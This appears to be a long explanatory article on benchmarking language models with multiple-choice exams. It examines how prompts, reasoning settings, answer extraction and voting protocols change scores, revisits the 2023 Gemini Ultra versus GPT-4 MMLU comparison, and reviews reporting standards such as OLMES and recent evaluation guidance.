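In Ku's experiment with majority voting, each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted. On the older questions, voting raised GPT-5's score from 97.3% on its first answers to 99.0%. It corrected 18 of the model's 28 errors and introduced none (p < 0.001). Ku calls the gain too small to matter in practice because it is below 2 points. Ku also describes the large models' errors as deterministic, but voting would not correct deterministic errors, and it corrected nearly two thirds of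 GPT-5's.

In the same experiment, GPT-5's first answers contained 28 errors, compared with 12 in the earlier run with the minimal prompt, though Ku mentions no change of prompt. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2 percent of the time, so some setting probably differed between the runs. If so, it changed the score more than any of the three prompts did.

When Ku shuffled the answer options, QwQ-32B's score stayed at 93.2%, although it lost 32 questions and gained 32 others.

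### Eight techniques on ten question sets

A prompt can change scores more on a harder exam. In July 2026, Preet and colleagues used ten question sets, including MedQA, MMLU-Pro, competition mathematics, graduate questions from many fields, and questions about industrial sensors. Nearly all the 4,348 questions have two to ten options. They compared a direct prompt, which asks for only the answer letter, with seven alternatives. They ran all eight prompts on 12 open or commercial models and used the same rule to extract every answer.

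They kept two groups of models apart. Eight models from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families ran without built-in reasoning. Four models, two from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, ran with reasoning on. The direct prompt averaged 48.27% in the group without reasoning and 70.84% in the group with it. The table shows each technique's change from that score, in points:

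| Technique | What the prompt adds | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Analogical | Write three similar solved questions first | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Plan-and-Solve | Gather information, make a plan, then answer | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Chain of thought | Think step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Chain of thought, expert | The same, as a reliability engineer | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Chain of thought, inductive | The same, with inductive reasoning | +3.92 | −0.17 |
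| Self-Generate | Write a background document, then answer from it | −1.09 | −2.95 |
| Prompt-Repeat | Repeat the direct prompt | −1.15 | −0.39 |

In the models without built-in reasoning, the five techniques that ask for reasoning all helped (p < 10⁻⁶ for each), and the differences among them were not significant. Telling the model to be a reliability engineer did no better than the plain request, in line with the results for expert personas on GPQA. Preet and colleagues conclude that all five work by getting the model to write out a derivation before it chooses an answer. Repeating the prompt, which lengthens it without asking for reasoning, did not help, so length alone cannot explain the gains.

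With reasoning on, none of these five techniques changed the average by more than 0.51 points, and neither did repeating the prompt. These results are better evidence of equivalence than the LSAT scores because the models still got nearly 30% of the questions wrong. Preet and colleagues did not run equivalence tests, but 90% intervals can be estimated from their p-values. Plan-and-Solve had the largest change, and its interval runs from a loss of about 1.3 points to a gain of about 0.3. The intervals for the other five also stay within 2 points of zero.

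These intervals treat each pairing of a model with a question set as an independent observation. The 40 pairings come from only four models, so another reasoning model could respond differently. Each set also counts equally, although the mathematics set has only 30 questions, so one answer changes its score by 3.3 points.

Self-Generate is the exception, lowering scores by 2.95 points in models with reasoning on and doing worse than the direct prompt in 29 of the 40 pairings. Without reasoning, the loss was 1.09 points, which was significant on only one of the two tests (p = 0.075 and p = 0.006). A likely cause is that the background document can be wrong, so the model reasons from false information. The other techniques add an instruction without changing the question.

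### How the extraction rule could have reversed the result

Self-Analogical had the highest average among the models without reasoning, but a different rule for extracting answers would have put it last by a wide margin. Its prompt asks for solved practice questions first, so about 95% of replies contained more than one answer in the required format, and in 72% the first answer differed from the last.

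Preet and colleagues scored the last answer, which gave one technique 52.96%. Scoring the first answer would have given it 22.50%, about 30 points lower, but would have changed the other techniques' scores by only 0.1 points on average. A poor extraction rule would therefore have penalised one technique heavily, even if the same rule had been used for all of them.

Self-Analogical was also at a disadvantage because Preet and colleagues used its template unchanged on all ten sets. The template includes a hint that the practice questions should involve "different failure modes", which makes sense for machinery but not for medicine. The researchers did not adapt any technique to a particular model, so adapted versions might score higher.

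Preet and colleagues ran each question only once per technique, whereas the Wharton reports ran each one many times. Neither they nor Ku varied the number of supplied examples. Self-Analogical is the closest to a few-shot prompt in either study, but the model writes its own examples, which may be wrong. The results therefore don't show whether supplied examples lower reasoning models' scores, as they did for o1-preview on MedQA.

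### Irrelevant prompts and a 256-token limit

One result from May 2026 seems to contradict the finding that wording matters little. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that have nothing to do with the exam but still raise scores. One casts the model as the steward of a silent ledger who must mark the single entry that balances. With such prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored 67.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 41.9% when asked only to think step by step.

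However, the researchers stopped every reply after 256 tokens, the same limit that cut off Verma's reasoning model before it could answer. The limit may also have cut off replies to the step-by-step prompt, while many of the winning prompts include an instruction to be brief. This may explain much of the gain, although Batorski and colleagues did not test it. The OpenBookQA results fit this explanation, since its short science questions need little working and the irrelevant prompts and the step-by-step prompt scored almost the same (95.7% and 95.8%). The experiment covers models of up to 27 billion parameters and gives little information about reasoning models that have enough tokens to finish.

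### Switching reasoning on

Both the LSAT study and the comparison of techniques also measured the effect of the reasoning setting itself. Points are a poor way to compare the results, because the exams differ so much in difficulty, so the last column shows the share of errors that reasoning removed:

| Model | Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
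| GPT-5.4 | 4,348 from ten sets | 61.20% | 73.94% | 12.74 points | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3,569 from nine sets | 68.11% | 70.22% | 2.10 points | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 1,037 from the LSAT | 95.5% | 98.8% | 3.4 points | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,037 from the LSAT | 95.4% | 97.9% | 2.5 points | 54% |

GPT-5 gained only about a quarter as many points on the LSAT as GPT-5.4 but removed 35 of 47 errors, which Ku understates as about half of the remaining errors. Nearly all of Claude Opus 4's gain came from logical reasoning questions, where its score rose by 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 on reading comprehension.

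Switching reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.74 points, far more than the 4 to 5 points that step-by-step prompts added for the Llama, Mistral and Granite models. But these gains come from different models, and Preet and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 only with the direct prompt. To compare the reasoning setting with the prompt, they would have had to ask the same models to think step by step with reasoning off.

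Once reasoning is on, a larger allowance adds little. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 reasoning tokens improved scores by 0.48 to 2.10 points across four model families. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.11% with the smaller limit, the same as with no reasoning, although it used an average of 406 reasoning tokens per question. The models used only 7 to 20 percent of the larger limit, so a higher one would probably not have helped. *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on 769 eight-option questions about quantum science. Accuracy fell markedly at the minimal reasoning setting and was already much higher at the low one. Asking ten models without built-in reasoning to think step by step usually gave only limited gains.

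### What "reasoning off" leaves on

Ariel and colleagues found that models sometimes reason even when the prompt forbids it, and switching off the reasoning setting does not always stop them either. In October 2026, Lei, Lin and colleagues measured this in *Thinking Inertia* on six models, using MMLU and MMLU-Pro among other tests. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text before the final answer contained at least one explicit step of inference, and its verdicts matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time.

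With reasoning off, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions still contained a reasoning step. Telling the models to answer directly without any reasoning cut this to 5%. Rates varied widely by model and subject. On MMLU's humanities questions, Qwen3-32B gave only the answer 95.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On science and mathematics questions, the rates were 36.4% for Qwen3-32B and 0.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

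In Lei and colleagues' tests on these two exams, visible reasoning raised the average score of four of the models by 5 points. The models scored 77.7% with reasoning off and no further instruction, and 72.7% when told to answer directly. Step-by-step prompts produced a similar gain in the comparison of techniques, although the models and questions differ.

The score dropped further, to 59.9%, when the researchers wrote the start of the reply themselves so that the answer had to come next. Some of this loss came from formatting, because some models left the answer box empty or put their working inside it. Still, writing the first words of a reply, which makes letter scoring work in a chat template, can stop a model from writing out its reasoning before it answers.

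This may explain why GPT-5.4 gained six times as much from reasoning as Claude Sonnet 4 did. In Lei and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 with reasoning off mostly gave bare answers to multiple-choice questions, even when the prompt said to think step by step, so switching reasoning on changed its behaviour completely. Lei and colleagues did not test Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been reasoning in its visible replies despite the direct prompt. Preet and colleagues confirmed that neither model produced hidden reasoning tokens when reasoning was off, but this check does not cover visible text. They kept every reply, so counting the words before each answer would test the explanation. Preet and colleagues suggest instead that Claude Sonnet 4 may do some of the reasoning internally without writing it down.

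GPT-5 still did hidden reasoning on 18.2% of questions when Preet and colleagues requested none, so they left its 16.86-point gain out of their comparison. If the same happened in Ku's experiment, reasoning raises GPT-5's LSAT score by more than the 3.4 points in the table.

Reasoning can also make a model miss questions it would otherwise get right. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested how well Qwen3 models follow instructions with reasoning on and off. Reasoning lowered the pass rate by 0.55 to 3.52 points, but between 10 and 20 percent of the prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. The models became worse at instructions about exact form, which could matter for an exam whose marking program accepts only one answer format. On the LSAT, GPT-5 with reasoning missed only 3 questions that it had got right without it, and Claude Opus 4 missed only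 7.

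## Gemini and GPT-4 on MMLU in December 2023

In December 2023 Google launched Gemini, a family of three models, and promoted it with a score on MMLU. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced in *Introducing Gemini* that the largest model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0% and was the first model to outperform human experts on the exam. Google's method was similar to that of Ku, who had each model answer LSAT questions five times and took the most common answer, but Google used 32 answers to each question.

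Google's product page listed this score beside 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure was OpenAI's published five-shot score, so the page compared 32 attempts with written reasoning to a single attempt in the usual format. A footnote on a later version of the page, published after the release of Gemini 1.5, states that the evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques".

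The claim that Gemini Ultra outperformed human experts was weak under any protocol. Ultra scored 90.04%, about 34 questions (0.24 points) above the experts, with a margin of error of 0.5 points either way. Hendrycks and colleagues had also based the human figure partly on guesses.

### Four scores and two leaders

The technical report that came out with the model, Google's *Gemini*, contains scores for both models under both protocols:

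| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% (published by OpenAI) | GPT-4, by 2.7 points |
| 32 chains of thought | 90.04% | 87.29% (run by Google) | Gemini Ultra, by 2.75 points |

At launch, Google compared Ultra's higher score with GPT-4's lower one, which came from a different protocol. This gave Ultra a lead of 3.6 points, larger than it had under either protocol. Changing the protocol added 6.3 points to Ultra's score and 0.9 to GPT-4's. The margin of error for comparing two separate scores on this exam is about 0.8 points, so chance doesn't explain the lead under either protocol.

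Google labels the second protocol "CoT@32". The 32 is the number of replies the model generates to each question, not the number of solved examples in the prompt. Nathan Lambert mistook it for 32-shot prompting in *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, published in Interconnects.

### From 32 replies to one answer

Google's name for the method is uncertainty-routed chain of thought. For each question it works like this:

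1. The model answers the question 32 times and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. The program counts how many replies chose each option.
3. If the share of the most common option is above a threshold, that option is the answer.
4. If not, the program ignores all 32 replies and uses the option that the model ranks most probable when it answers directly, without reasoning.

Google chose the threshold separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions and not the test. Here are two invented questions with an invented threshold of 60%:

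| Question | Votes for A, B, C, D | Largest share | Direct answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 26, 1 | 81% | B | C, from the vote |
| 2 | 12, 9, 7, 4 | 38% | B | B, from the fallback |

The fallback rests on the idea that a model whose replies disagree may be reasoning itself away from a better first choice. In an appendix, Google compared the full method with its parts:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
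|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Vote over 32 replies, no fallback | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Vote with threshold and fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Nearly all of Ultra's gain depended on combining direct answers with votes. The full method scored 5 points higher than the plain vote. The two differ only on questions where agreement was below the threshold, and there Ultra's direct answers got about 700 more questions right than its votes. The full method differs from direct answering only on questions above the threshold, where the votes got about 840 more right. Ultra therefore did much better by reasoning than by answering directly when its replies agreed, and much worse when they didn't. For GPT-4, switching to the direct answer below the threshold made almost no difference.

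Without the fallback, GPT-4 would have led by about 2.3 points, and with one direct answer the two models were nearly tied. Gemini Ultra led in only one of the four set-ups for which Google had scores. Nothing in the report shows that Google chose the method because it put Ultra ahead. A developer would naturally keep the method that worked best on its own model, but that method is not a neutral test of another developer's model.

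Google's direct-answer score for GPT-4 was 84.2%, 2.2 points below OpenAI's five-shot score of 86.4%. Google's appendix doesn't give the number of examples or the thresholds, so readers can't tell whether the prompt, the version of GPT-4 or the scoring path caused the gap. If Google's measurement replaces OpenAI's, GPT-4's clear five-shot lead over Gemini almost disappears.

### Microsoft's reply

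On December 12, six days after the launch, Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main partner, published Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*. Its researchers had run GPT-4 on all of MMLU with Medprompt, their method of retrieved examples, written reasoning and votes over shuffled options:

| GPT-4 with | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Five examples | 86.4% |
| Medprompt, 5 runs per question | 89.1% |
| Medprompt, 20 runs per question | 89.56% |
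| Medprompt+ | 90.10% |

Medprompt+ adds a simpler prompt to the elaborate one and combines their answers, using GPT-4 and its confidence in each candidate answer to guide the choice. Microsoft acknowledged that this is close to Google's idea of falling back on a simple answer. Medprompt+ needed token probabilities that OpenAI's public interface did not provide at the time, so outsiders could not reproduce the top score.

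GPT-4's new lead over Ultra was 0.06 points, or about 8 questions out of 14,042, which is too small to show which model is better. The gain from 86.4% is also hard to interpret. Microsoft's chart lists that score for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, but it is identical to OpenAI's figure for the original version. If Microsoft reused the older figure, part of the gain may come from the newer model.

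Lambert objected that Microsoft could not know what Ultra would score with Medprompt, because Google had not released the model. That seems right, and nobody outside Google could check Ultra's score either. Lambert made the same complaint about Google, but it is only partly fair because Google had used its own method to test GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface.

GPT-4 scored 87.29% with Google's method and 90.10% with Microsoft's, Medprompt+. That 2.8-point difference is as large as either lead in the first table. Google had apparently not found GPT-4's best score, and it had little reason to keep looking. Each team's best score therefore depends on the model, but also on how long the team searched, how many replies it generated and how well it knew the model. Microsoft said its work took a couple of days. A fair comparison would have tested both models with both methods, using the same number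 of replies per question, but there is no score for Gemini Ultra with Medprompt+.

Giving Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 the same number of examples did not make the comparison equal either. The forum post *Gemini vs. GPT4*, by patrickvonplaten, listed four tests on which both models had scores with equal numbers of examples. Ultra led by half a point or less on two, while GPT-4 led on MMLU and, by 7.5 points, on HellaSwag. But Google had kept text matching HellaSwag's training questions out of Ultra's training data. When Google's researchers trained Ultra briefly on such text, Ultra's HellaSwag score rose from 87.8% with ten examples to 96.0% with one. How much of that text GPT-4 had seen is unknown.

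### What Google and its critics could each say

Google could fairly say that it had hidden nothing, because its technical report included like-for-like scores. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, pointed critics to those scores, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* Google had also run GPT-4 with the new method and tuned the threshold for it, which raised GPT-4's score in the table.

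There is also a good argument for the method as a measure of what a model is capable of. Using it raised the score by 6 points with the same weights, which is evidence that the model already had much of the knowledge. A prompt that asks for the answer letter immediately hides some of that knowledge. Nori and colleagues had made much the same case for Medprompt about a week before the launch.

Users did not get answers chosen by a vote among 32 replies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz hoped that Google would build the method into its chatbot as a paid option. Without that option, the five-shot score was arguably closer to what a user could expect, although a chatbot that reasons in its reply also differs from the five-shot test.

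The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks* calls Google's launch message "somewhat misleading", which seems about right. Someone who read only the announcement would have learned that Ultra beat GPT-4 by 3.6 points, but not that it lost under the protocol everyone else was using. Google's main text has the same problem, because there Google compares 90.04% with a previous best of 86.4% and gives Ultra's 83.7% only in the table.

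Outside researchers could test only the smaller Gemini Pro. Google reported that it scored 71.8% with five examples and 79.13% with a routed vote over eight chains of thought. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), by Akter and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, reported 64.1% with five examples and 60.6% with chain of thought, according to The Decoder. Chain of thought raised the score by about 7 points in Google's test and lowered it by 3.5 in Carnegie Mellon's. Part of the gap comes from questions that Google's safety filters blocked, which were counted as wrong. Carnegie Mellon's test also had no vote or fallback, which may explain more of the gap if Pro's reasoning was as uneven as Ultra's.

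Comparisons of MMLU scores from different set-ups continued after this episode. According to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o compared that model's score with chain of thought to other models' scores from different set-ups, including different numbers of examples.

### How laboratories state their settings in 2026

Google has since changed its reporting rules. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports "single attempt" scores unless otherwise specified, which allow no majority voting or parallel computation at test time. Ultra's 90.04% would not have qualified as a single-attempt score. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the May methods note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, uses the same rule. The note covers one multiple-choice exam in some detail, MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images and offers up to ten options for each.

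Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the June document on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports a multilingual MMLU score for Mythos 5 of 93.2%, averaged over 42 languages. The two companies disclose similar things:

| | Google, MMMU-Pro | Anthropic, multilingual MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Not given | Not given |
| Wording of the prompt | Not given | Not given |
| Runs | One attempt per question, averaged over several trials on smaller exams | One trial |
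| Settings | Default sampling | Maximum reasoning effort, up to 32,768 tokens per reply |
| Rivals' scores, as a rule | Developers' own figures | Developers' own figures or public leaderboards |
| Exceptions | Google ran Claude Opus 4.7 itself | Anthropic ran some evaluations itself |

Anthropic usually averages five trials and discloses exceptions, as it does for this score, which comes from a single trial. Using one trial makes little difference on an exam with thousands of questions in each of 42 languages. On two other multilingual exams, Mythos 5 scored 92.9% and 90.5% over five trials each.

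Neither company gives the number of examples, which Google printed beside most scores in its 2023 table. Current reasoning models probably get none, but readers have to guess. The omission matters less than it would have in 2023, since Preet and colleagues found that wording hardly changes the average score of a model with reasoning on. The effort setting, which Anthropic states, has taken over much of the 32 replies' role of raising scores with more computation.

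Missing details can make a score impossible to check. In 2025 a user reported on Google's developer forum, in *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, that two Gemini models scored 3 to 4 points below Google's published 82.8% and 86.4% when run with OpenAI's public testing program. The gap is only 6 to 8 answers out of 198 questions, and some of it may be variation between runs. But the testing company Artificial Analysis also got lower scores than Google, and the choice of questions can't explain the gap because every test used the same ones. The user asked which prompt and settings Google had used.

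Both companies' comparisons have a weakness in how they obtain rivals' scores. When a company tests a rival's model itself, as Google did with GPT-4, readers may suspect that it tried harder to get a high score from its own model. Using the rival's published score avoids that suspicion, but the two scores may then come from different prompts, numbers of runs and effort settings. This is how Google came to compare Gemini's 90.04% with GPT-4's 86.4%. Google's note tries to limit the problem by using rivals' results at maximum reasoning settings where they exist.

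A newer complication is that a different model may answer some of the questions. Anthropic's safety classifiers stop Fable 5 from answering some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and in Anthropic's apps an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, lists Anthropic's own GPQA Diamond score as 94%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI tested Fable 5 with the fallback on and got 93.18%, but the score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong.

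The two scores differ by about 75 of the 198 questions. Each accurately describes a product customers can buy, because the apps switch models automatically and Anthropic's API doesn't by default.

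## How to report few-shot results so that models can be compared

Readers can use either of Fable 5's two GPQA Diamond scores if they know which set-up produced it. Comparing two models is harder, because readers also need to know whether both scores came from the same set-up. Using the same set-up for both is not always fair, though, since a prompt template that suits one model may suit another badly.

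An evaluator can choose prompts in one of three ways. Giving every model the same prompt shows how the models perform under identical conditions. Searching for the best prompt for each model shows what each can do when its prompt is chosen carefully. Running each model with many prompts and reporting the distribution of its scores shows what to expect when nobody knows which prompt suits the model.

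### Match the scoring, then decide about the prompts

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which separates the two halves of a protocol. The Network connects government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, and this is its first guidance document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

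The guidance recommends always scoring every model's outputs with the same criteria and graders. Prompts and settings should also be the same if the purpose is to test models under identical conditions. To find out what a model is capable of, an evaluator should instead look for the prompts and settings that produce its best performance, because a poor result with a prompt that works badly for the model is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one.

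Using the same scoring rule for every model doesn't guarantee comparable scores. Preet and colleagues' first-answer rule, applied to every technique, would still have lowered one technique's score by 30 points. The scoring method has to find each model's answer about equally often, so an evaluator should count unreadable replies separately for each model. Many commercial providers withhold token probabilities, so comparing an open model with a commercial one usually means scoring written replies for both.

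The Network took its design principles from a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced the draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The draft describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST does not seem to have published a final version by early December 2026, and the Network's July document still links to the draft.

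One of the responses, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), asks evaluators to measure how much results vary with factors such as prompt format, by repeating every task and rephrasing the instructions. The NIST draft warns that the statistical analysis may leave out such factors. It treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers would make repetition a basic requirement. Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models acting as agents, so it gives no figure for exams, but the Wharton reports found the same kind of instability on single GPQA questions.

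### One prompt for every model

A fixed prompt costs one run per model, and anybody can repeat the test if the prompt is public. An evaluator who publishes it in advance also can't adjust it later to favour one model. For multiple-choice exams the most thorough attempt at such a standard is by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They began by collecting scores that different publications had given for the same models on ARC-Challenge. Three of the models and five of the sources are enough to show the problem (accuracies in percent):

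| | Open LLM Leaderboard | Llama 2 paper | Mistral 7B paper | Llama 3 model card | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | | 55.5 | | 78.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.2 | | | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| Examples | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| What the program scored | Option text | Option text | Probably option text | Letter | Letter |

On the leaderboard, the three models are within 0.8 points of each other. The Llama 3 model card also reports results with 25 examples, but these are based on scoring the answer letters, and Llama-3-8B leads Llama-2-13B by 11 points. Someone who took one score from each source could get a gap between those two models of anywhere from about 1 to 30 points.

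OLMES fixes the choices that the publications had made differently:

- Each question starts with "Question:" and ends with "Answer:", with a few exceptions and no general instruction.
- Each option has a plain letter with a space in front, so that the label in the list and the letter after "Answer:" are the same token.
- Each exam has five examples, which the team picked by hand from the training questions. They checked the quality and spread the correct answers over the letters, to avoid sets with four A's and one B.
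- Where the program scores option texts, the standard states how to correct for their length or general probability on each exam. On ARC-Challenge the chosen correction came within 0.2 points, on average, of whichever one suited each model best.
- On most exams with more than 1,500 questions, the program draws 1,000 at random with a fixed seed. MMLU keeps all 14,042.

OLMES scores every model both by letter and by option text and keeps the higher result, because small base models often can't use lettered options. This is its one exception to treating models identically, and it biases scores upward slightly. If the two methods worked equally well and gave independent scores, keeping the higher one would add about 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge, and it adds less in practice because both methods use the same questions. But using the wrong method can lower a model's score by 20 points or more.

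The Allen Institute continued to use OLMES for its own models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows its prompt format, examples and probability correction, and again reports the better of the two scoring methods. Continued use by one institute doesn't show that competing laboratories have agreed on a common format. OLMES also covers only base models. Instruction-tuned models have different chat templates, so even a fixed prompt becomes a somewhat different string of tokens for each model.

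The main drawback of a fixed prompt is that part of the ranking reflects how well each model happens to perform with that prompt. Polo and colleagues found little consistency across models in which templates gave better scores, so no template is neutral. A standard such as OLMES can only ensure that all models are tested with the same arbitrary choice.

### The best prompt for each model

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a leaderboard misses by using a fixed prompt. They took Stanford's HELM with its usual prompt, which includes no examples or reasoning, and added prompts built with DSPy. In DSPy, a programmer declares the model's inputs and outputs, and the software writes the prompt and can search for a better one. They tested six models on seven question sets, with one run at temperature 0. Five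 sets covered general or medical multiple-choice questions and similar tasks, and two covered calculation.

Four kinds of prompt competed with HELM's own:

1. The plain DSPy prompt keeps HELM's instruction and changes only the layout.
2. The chain-of-thought prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning.
3. BFRS, the first optimiser, runs the model on training questions and keeps the replies that were right as possible examples. It then tries 16 random sets of up to three examples and keeps the set that scores best on separate validation questions.
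4. MIPROv2, the second optimiser, also has a language model propose new instructions. It searches over pairs of an instruction and a set of examples, in 13 trials.

The accuracies below are percentages on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with margins of error of about 3 points. The last column comes from a side experiment in which the team ran the optimiser GEPA outside DSPy.

| Model | HELM | Plain DSPy | Chain of thought | BFRS | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
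|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1 | 78.4 | 76.2 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 77.7 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.7 | 62.7 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 60.7 | 67.6 | 71.1 | 68.7 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.9 | 41.7 | 66.2 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 55.1 |

When each model is scored with its best prompt from the first five columns, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passes o3-mini, and GPT-4o and Qwen3 4B both pass Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 4B, which is about 18 times smaller than Llama, goes from 19.8 points behind it to 0.1 ahead. The order of the models changed on five of the seven question sets.

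Aali and colleagues report that the best prompt raised scores by an average of 6 percentage points, which they write as 6%. They picked each model's best prompt by its test scores, which a user could not have known beforehand, but this matters little to the average. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, without any prompt search, raised the average over all models and question sets from 60.5% to 66.2%. Adding up to three well-chosen examples and a rewritten instruction with the two optimisers raised it only to 66.3%. The gain was smallest for o3-mini, at 2.3 points, because it reasons without being asked.

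Most of the changes in ranking did not need a separate prompt for each model. When all six models get the same chain-of-thought prompt on MMLU-Pro, the order differs from HELM's in one place, with Claude ahead of o3-mini. The other two reversals appear only after a prompt search for each model, and the one between Qwen and Llama is a difference of 0.1 points. With GEPA, Llama leads Qwen again, by more than 8 points. Averaged over the question sets, o3-mini still ranks first and Claude second with their best prompts.

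Some score changes may have nothing to do with ability. On GPQA, the plain DSPy prompt, with HELM's instruction and no request for reasoning, raised Llama's score from 40.4% to 55.8% and o3-mini's from 57.6% to 66.6%. HELM scored every reply the same way, so the new layout may have made the answers easier to find. Comparing the share of unreadable replies under the two layouts would show whether that happened.

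Llama scored 8.2 points lower with the prompt tuned by MIPROv2 than with HELM's untuned prompt. The optimiser had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for MMLU-Pro, so one validation question was worth nearly 3 points, and a prompt could easily score highest by luck. A team that had committed to using MIPROv2 for every model would have reported 56.5% as Llama's tuned score.

The GPQA tuning and test questions appear to overlap, although the paper says that the optimisers never saw the test questions. It lists 448 questions for tuning and 446 for testing, but the main GPQA set has only 448, so the two lists must share most of their questions unless some came from elsewhere. The effect on the scores is probably small, because a prompt could include at most three of the shared questions as examples, and chain of thought without any tuning gives most of the gain. The overlap could still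 account for some of the 2 to 3 points by which the best tuned prompts beat chain of thought for Claude and o3-mini.

The International Network describes tuning of this kind as elicitation and calls a failure to separate tuning questions from test questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in it. Its guidance suggests a split into three sets with no question in common:

- two to five questions for looking at replies by hand
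- 70 to 80 percent of the questions for trying out prompts and settings
- 20 to 30 percent for the final score, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over

These shares are only a starting point. On GPQA Diamond they would leave 40 to 59 questions for the final score, and a score of 70% would have a margin of error of 12 to 14 points either way, which is too wide to tell most pairs of models apart. According to the guidance, the absolute number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage. For an exam this small, it would usually be better to tune the prompt on a different exam of the same kind and keep all 198 questions for the test, although the prompt may then fit less well.

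The other condition is that each model gets equal effort. Aali and colleagues gave each model the same number of trials, which a developer comparing its own model with a rival's has little reason to do. The Network asks evaluators to record every change to the protocol, why they made it and how it affected the results, so that others can judge whether the final set-up was a fair test. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues go further and ask evaluators to register their plan before they run anything, as researchers do for drug trials, and to explain any departure from it. A registered plan would have shown whether Google had decided, before it saw the results, to compare Gemini's score over 32 replies with GPT-4's five-shot score, though it would not have prevented the comparison.

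### Many prompts for each model

Reporting the distribution of a model's scores across many prompts avoids having to decide which prompt is right. It also shows readers how far a score might fall with a bad prompt, which a score from a single fixed or tuned prompt can't show. It requires more runs, though PromptEval reduces the number. If many of the prompts didn't instruct the model to answer with a letter, every model would look inconsistent.

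The average over several templates is a better estimate of typical performance than any one score, and a formula shows how much better. Suppose that an evaluator draws T templates at random from a pool and n questions from a stock of similar ones, and runs every template on every question. The variance of the average score is then

σ²(template)/T + σ²(item)/n + σ²(interaction)/(nT)

The first variance measures how much templates differ in general quality, and the second measures how much questions differ in difficulty. The third covers cases where a template suits one question and not another, and with a single run it also includes the model's randomness. More templates reduce only the first and third terms, and more questions reduce only the second and third. Extra runs of the same prompt reduce only the random part of the third.

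The following calculation uses a template variance of 1.44 squared points, the square of the 1.2-point standard deviation estimated earlier for MMLU. An answer that is right 75% of the time has a variance of 1,875 squared points. The split of this variance into 1,400 for the questions and 475 for the interaction is invented.

| Templates | Questions | Replies needed | Template term | Item term | Interaction term | Standard error |
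|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.44 | 1.40 | 0.48 | 1.82 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.29 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 1.34 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.44 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 1.35 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.44 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 1.28 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.02 points |

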